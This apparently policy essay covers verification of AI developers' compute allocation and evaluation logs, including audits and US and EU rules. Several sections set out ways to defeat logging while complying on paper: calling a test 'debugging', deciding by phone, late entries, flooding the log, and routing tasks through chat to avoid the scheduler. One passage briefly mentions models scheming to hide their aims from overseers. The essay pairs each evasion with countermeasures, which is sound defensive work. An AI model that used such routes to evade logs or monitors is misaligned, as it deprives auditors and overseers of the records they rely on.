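### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), which companies could start without new hardware. A company regularly publishes how it divided its compute between different uses, and an outside auditor checks the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the details.

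The company first builds a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of GPU, the time, and the following:

| Type of job | Other facts to record | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's key, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training | None |
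| Using models inside the company | Key, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training | AI research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens | Jobs that it monitors |

For the last three types, the company also keeps the transcript unless it has promised not to retain the data.

AI agents now start many experiments themselves, so without these links an auditor could find a large training job and not know whether a person or an agent had launched it, or why.

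Next, the company converts the hours on different GPUs into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance the abilities of AI models and those that do not. Work that helps both safety and abilities counts as advancing abilities. Dean and Larsen acknowledge having no precise definition and many edge cases. Idle chips, including spares and new machines not yet in use, have their own category.

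They illustrate the result with two invented disclosures:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI abilities, including customer traffic that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish such a disclosure every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects it had classed as not advancing abilities, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. A project that used 10% of the compute in this category would have about a 96% chance of appearing among 30 independent draws, and one that used 1% would have about a 26% chance.

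Dean and Larsen suggest giving the figures legal weight by including them in the framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures. They expect that executives liable for the figures would want to check them carefully.

### What the auditor has to check

Lifland gives the auditor two tasks, which match the division that Baker and colleagues make. The auditor has to check that the company used the compute in the database as it claims, and that it has no other compute. For the first task, an auditor could pick entries at random and repeat some of the jobs. The second requires evidence from outside the database, such as cloud bills, chip purchases or power readings. The company could also commit each day's entries to a witnessed log, which would stop it from quietly reclassifying old jobs before an audit.

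Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. The attacks that worry them most include using outside compute and classifying AI capabilities research as something else. Both can happen without anyone deliberately lying, for example if staff choose the convenient category in every doubtful case. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure explicitly deny both practices.

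They argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even when companies are trying hard to evade it, though this is an estimate for a system that does not exist yet. If this means 6% of all compute, the error for a company with 100,000 H100s would be 6,000 chips, which at full speed could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs in about 19 days and one of 10²⁶ in a little over six months. Under the 15% cap on research into AI abilities that the proposal considers, the company could be using 21% of its compute for that research, 40% more than the limit.

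With a 6% error, an auditor could detect a major change, such as a company moving from 66% to 20%, but not a single test. The company has 216 million GPU-hours in a quarter, and the 23% run would use about three GPU-hours. That run should have its own entry in the database, since Dean and Larsen count evaluations as internal use of models. An auditor looking for unlogged tests should therefore sample the evaluation entries with equal probability, because sampling in proportion to compute would almost never select a job that small.

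Cankaya doubts that shares of compute are useful evidence, even about training. The working paper argues that a company could meet a limit on total FLOPs, or on the split between training and other uses, and still develop or use a forbidden model. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every computation. VCAD is less demanding because it leaves most of the evidence in a database that the company writes, which also means a company could start using it this year.

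### Whether a cap on compute is the right rule

The AI Futures Project wants the disclosures mainly as a basis for slowing AI development. In a post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

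Lifland also argues that delaying only training runs would work poorly, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and progress could jump once training resumed. A cap on all research compute would slow those discoveries too.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers to stop companies from using their newest models internally. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds a compute cap similarly good or slightly better, and a combination of the two ideal. The choice makes less difference for verification than it seems, because an auditor checking that nobody inside the company is using a new model still has to account for the company's chips and know which models they are running.

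### Prototypes and readiness

Work in this area has moved beyond papers to building and testing. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (TIME, August 2026), Perrigo reported that a small group of engineers was building technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, an engineering company in the field, has published a first test of wiping chip memory, which Cankaya lists among the defences against evasion. Tom Milton discussed verification technology for a slowdown in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 23 October.

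In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, recommends that interview as an introduction but writes that the tools are not ready to deploy. The post suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would later allow them to reopen for permitted work.

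The first version of verification may cover only inference, the use of finished models. Inspectors would recompute a sample of outputs to check that monitored chips run only approved models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that this could support a complete pause on training. Checking that a training run stays under a FLOP limit is probably harder, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into the easier inference check. Most existing law on training compute sets thresholds and duties rather than banning training, so it would also need the harder check.

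Cost may not be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, estimates that the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The figures come from advocates of the plan, and nobody has yet equipped a whole data centre to test them.

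Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most readily available options because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips would involve many engineers over several months, whereas one tester can start a hacking test alone in an afternoon.

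## Meeting a logging rule while defeating its purpose

The developer in the example could follow a logging rule exactly and still hide its 23% run. It would only have to control what counts as a test, who records the result, and when, without breaking a hash function or forging a signature. How much control it has over these choices depends partly on the law.

### What current rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Its narrow record-keeping rule requires a company that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted text for five years. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect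 on 1 January 2027, has the same rule. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The logging rule in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act covers events that "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, record while operating, but not a developer's tests of a general-purpose model. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rule, which was due to apply that August. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which asks for records of evaluations and key safety decisions. In the United States, the six companies' promise to hire auditors implements the White House Accord of September 2026.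 Reuters reported that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Rule | Records the developer must keep | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted text of published documents, 5 years | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a new state office | January 2027 |
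| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and 5 years more | Yearly independent audit | 2028 for the framework and audits |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation | National regulators | December 2027 for most systems, August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions of evaluations, results and safety decisions, 10 years | The EU's AI Office can ask for them | Published July 2025 |
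| White House Accord | Depends on the coming standards | Outside auditors, hired by 31 December 2026 | September 2026 |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to log its tests or make any record tamper-evident. Article 12 does not require tamper-evidence either, and the Code of Practice lets the company choose the form of storage. The Accord's standards are the next opportunity to require tamper-evidence.

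New York came closer in December 2025. According to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), the version signed that month required developers to keep their safety protocol, with records of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Those records would have helped to show whether the threshold was 20% or 25% on the day of the decision. That version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked specificity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments then aligned it with California's law. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE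 Act)*.

The Illinois auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit and must assess the company's internal controls. But the developer may restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials. If the developer applied these restrictions to tree heads, the auditor could not keep the one it would need next year to detect a rewritten log. The state could prevent this by ruling that tree heads are not confidential.

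All three laws also require large developers to send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each summary could include a tree head on one line, which would give the state a series of heads. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements by rule, so it might be able to require this without a new law. Its capacity is less certain. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a separate enforcement unit in November.

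Opinions differ on how much California can verify under SB 53. Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), says the law trusts companies to disclose and empowers the government to verify, but calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection, since it gives no agency a right to inspect test records.

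### Calling a test "debugging"

Suppose the rule requires the developer to log every evaluation. A tester runs all 100 hacking tasks on checkpoint 41, sees a score of 23%, and leaves the run out of the log, describing it as a check that the software works. The tester may even believe this description.

Drug laboratories have done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cited companies for testing real drug samples during supposed trial runs of their equipment. The FDA's data integrity guidance forbids repeating tests until a sample passes, which the agency calls "testing into compliance".

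To counter this, the rule should define a test by facts that software can check. Any run that loads a release candidate's weights and the tasks of a listed test goes into the log, whatever its purpose. The tester can still label the run "debugging", but an auditor can judge the label, because finding a software fault rarely takes 100 tasks with five attempts each. Any exemption for small runs should limit the total number of tasks for each checkpoint. If it exempted every run of up to ten tasks, the tester could split a 100-task test into ten runs.

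### Deciding by phone

Now suppose the log contains both runs. The heads of safety and product agree by phone to disregard the 23%, and the log's only record of their decision is an approval that cites entry 1,655.

US securities firms show how this can happen under strict record-keeping rules. Brokers must preserve their business communications, and for decades those that stored them electronically had to use write-once storage. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because its staff, including managing directors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from 2018 to 2020. The firm had preserved none of these messages. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay over $1.1 billion in total for similar failures. The official archives were in order but did not contain these conversations. JPMorgan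 acknowledged that its failures had permanently deprived the SEC's staff of some evidence.

Some of the people who used the unofficial channels were responsible for stopping others from using them, so a similar ban at an AI developer would need checks on senior staff too. Investigators can look for a message on the phone of anyone who sent or received it, but they must rely on witnesses to learn about a conversation in a corridor.

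The signed reasons in the approval record can limit the damage, because the two executives would have to justify their private agreement in writing. They could write a pretext, but if they blamed a tuned scaffold, for example, its earlier versions should show whether anyone had tuned it.

### Testing one model and releasing another

If a developer tests checkpoint 41 but sells checkpoint 43, the two have different weight hashes, which anyone with both records can compare. Gradual changes after release are harder to police. The developer could release checkpoint 41, then give it web access, a longer memory and extra training on security software. The state laws require a new report when a model is "substantially modified", but they let each developer define that term in its own framework.

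UK AISI's more concrete list of events that can justify new tests includes fine-tuning for a particular field, longer context windows, new tools such as web search, and advances elsewhere, such as a new agent framework that draws more ability out of the same model. A developer could put such a list in its safety framework and log the manifest's hash at every change. Each new hash would then require either a new test or a signed reason why the list does not apply. Outside advances would not change the hash, so somebody would still have to watch for them.

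### Choosing the weaker set-up

The 17% run had fewer tools, fewer tokens and one attempt per task. The developer can log this run truthfully and call it the official measurement. If regulation made developers justify the assumptions behind their tests, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, the developer would have to explain why an attacker would stop after one attempt.

A rule that the highest score always counts would punish developers for repeated testing, so a developer would run the test once and stop. Suppose a model's true success rate is 17%, below the 20% threshold. On one 100-task test, it has about a 17% probability of scoring above 20% by chance. Over ten runs, the probability that at least one score exceeds the threshold is about 85%.

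It is better to fix the set-up and the number of runs in advance and use the average. The average of five runs of the strong set-up would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with four for a single run. The developer could discard a run only for a fault it had listed beforehand or one an auditor accepted.

### Vague entries and unread approvals

The log entry "Hacking test completed, results in line with expectations" would satisfy a rule that requires only an entry for each test, even though nobody could prove it false. The logging software can refuse an entry that lacks a score, a weight hash or a test version. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*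 proposes reporting principles meant to make results from different evaluators comparable.

Some log entries will still contain free text, most likely the reasons for setting runs aside. If a reason is as vague as "scaffold issues", an auditor can treat it as missing and keep using the 23% figure until the developer identifies the specific fault.

Required fields don't stop an approver from signing without reading. Airport X-ray software sometimes shows screeners a fake image of a weapon to see whether they notice. An auditor could similarly slip flawed files into the approval queue, such as one whose test record has a different weight hash from the model up for release. If the head of safety signs it, the approval software cancels the approval and logs the failure. An approver who signs everything would fail the first time. The method works only for approvals that are frequent enough to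 hide a fake among them, such as those for system prompts and tools. Major releases happen only a few times a year, so the head of safety would recognise an invented one.

### Entering records late

A developer could wait until the end of the quarter to log its runs, when it knows which scores are harmful. Before then, it could drop the 23% run or invent a reason for it that fits later events.

In one of the largest cases of falsified laboratory records, the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in total. Among other things, it had given the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps. The laboratory had tested some batches weeks or months after the reported dates. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been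 months apart. The FDA relied on the dates the company supplied, and an outside timestamp on each result would have shown that they were false.

If the developer logs the start of each AI test and witnesses sign a new head every hour, an entry dated 1 September that first appears under a head from 30 September is visibly late. Honest companies will have some late entries after power cuts and software faults, so the rule should allow late entries that come with an explanation. The auditor can look for a pattern in the late entries. For example, if one run in ten scores above a threshold but all five late entries are for such runs, the probability of this by chance is one in 100,000.

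### Burying the run or destroying the evidence

A developer can flood the log without falsifying any entry. The developer in the example has 40 runs of the hacking test on checkpoint 41, few enough for an auditor to open them all, but it could run the test 4,000 times instead. If nearly all of those runs used the weak set-up, and that set-up's true success rate was 17%, a search for scores above 20% would return roughly 700 runs that scored that high by luck. The 23% run would look like another of these.

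The auditor can counter this by grouping runs by their tools, token limits and number of attempts. Grouping by the hash of the set-up would be a mistake, because the developer could change the hash each time by changing one comma in the prompt. The 23% run is then one of the few in the group with the strong set-up, and the auditor can ask for more runs like it. Flooding that group as well would defeat the developer's purpose, because thousands of honest runs would reveal the model's true score very precisely.

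Finally, the developer could log everything properly and later destroy the transcripts, the encryption keys or the random numbers in the commitments, leaving only hashes. The auditor would count the missing items as failed checks, but the evidence would be gone. The state laws do not forbid this, since their five-year rule protects only text that a developer has redacted from a public document.

The SEC's rules long required brokers with electronic archives to name a third party who could hand over the records if the firm did not. An AI developer could leave encrypted transcripts with a custodian and split the key between itself and a regulator, so that neither could read them alone. A second regulator or an auditor would need to hold a spare share of the key in case the developer destroyed its own. If all 2,000 runs were as long as the 23% run, at 100 million tokens each, the transcripts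 would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

### Logging when a job gets its computers

Several of these evasions depend on a person deciding whether and when to make an entry. A developer can remove that choice by having the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to GPUs, write the first entry. No job would get a GPU until the log recorded its job number, its program's hash and which weights it would load. The tester could not forget to log a run, log it late, or omit it by calling it debugging. Large clusters already have schedulers, so this may be the cheapest effective measure for an honest company worried about its own staff.

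A tester could get around the scheduler by sending the 100 tasks through the company's internal chat service, where they would look like ordinary traffic. Test designers can detect this by putting a unique marker string in every task and having software search the traffic for it. A tester who knew about the marker could delete it, so the software should also search for the text of the tasks. Moving the weights to a rented machine would avoid both checks, but copying terabytes of weights out of the company should set off its security alarms.

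The developer still runs the scheduler and can create an exception, so outsiders have to check the scheduler's job list against independent evidence, as with other compute records.

### Announcing tests in advance

Medicine adopted advance registration because researchers could choose, after seeing the data, which result of a trial to report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments and dietary supplements funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other practices also changed, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

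An AI developer could register the tests, set-ups, number of runs and pass marks for its next model before training ends. It would not need to publish the details, because a witnessed commitment would fix them in advance. If the developer then released the model without reporting a registered test, an outsider would know what to ask for, somewhat as a domain owner knows which certificates should exist.

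Even with registration, a developer can run a test privately first, and it might register only tests it expects to pass. A regulator could therefore name a minimum set of tests. Researchers also discover new dangers during testing, so the plan must allow extra tests, clearly marked as additions.

### Staff who report, and what a false entry costs

A tester who saw the 23% result knows about it even if the log omits it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, and a release that breaks the company's own framework is a violation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

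The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed the run in the job queue might not. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill removed contractors from the protection. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

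The Ranbaxy case began when Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, took his concerns to the FDA in 2005. He received about $48.6 million from the settlement eight years later. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who sues successfully, but offers no reward. A signed receipt from the log would also help, because the tester would not have to take a secret transcript home as proof.

The laws also penalize lying, but the fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, as does the Illinois General Assembly's bill. These penalties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer thought it had a 5% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, its expected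 fine would be $50,000, much less than the cost of delaying a major release by a week. By comparison, JPMorgan paid $125 million over missing messages, 125 times California's maximum for one violation.

Each state prohibits materially false or misleading statements about risk or about compliance with the framework. None of the laws mentions false entries in internal records, and all of them exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption is fair to a head of safety who honestly believed that the 23% run was faulty, but it also protects one who deliberately avoided finding out. Logged reasons help distinguish the two. Anthropic has called for a federal law that would explicitly forbid lying about compliance with a framework or punishing employees who raise concerns. Such a law would do more if it also covered records shown to an auditor and applied to the individual who signs.

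### Evaluators inside the company

A log cannot overhear the phone call between the two executives, but somebody working in the building might learn of it. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The letter asks all frontier companies to take in outside evaluators and sets five conditions:

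- The evaluators are independent, and no payment depends on their findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part and may disagree in public.
- They can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings, with limited, temporary redactions.
- The company may not retaliate, and their funding continues if the findings are unflattering.
- They have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

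The last condition matters most in the example. An evaluator with that access could read the job queue, find the "debugging" run and ask the tester about it the same week. This access goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which happens once a year and lets the developer control what the auditor may write down. The letter allows an exception for customers' data, and a dishonest developer might run its test from an account that looked like a customer's. The evaluators could ask for a program that searches customer traffic for test tasks and shows them nothing else.

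Apollo Research, one of the organisations now working inside OpenAI, argues that third parties should examine the later stages of training as well as the finished model. They would assess earlier checkpoints, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it, but such an assessor would probably also find the 23% run. The developer would also find it harder to submit checkpoint 40 without explaining what was wrong with checkpoint 41.

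Evaluators depend on the company's cooperation, and close daily contact can make them reluctant to accuse people they know. Apollo Research has published norms under which it excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Because these are an evaluator's promises about its own conduct, the Forum calls in its letter for such conditions to be standardised and enforced. It also describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside access.

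Evaluators and logs can each make up for gaps in the other. An evaluator can notice that a test was never logged. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the log's tree heads when their contract ends gives the next evaluator a way to check that nobody has changed the earlier records.
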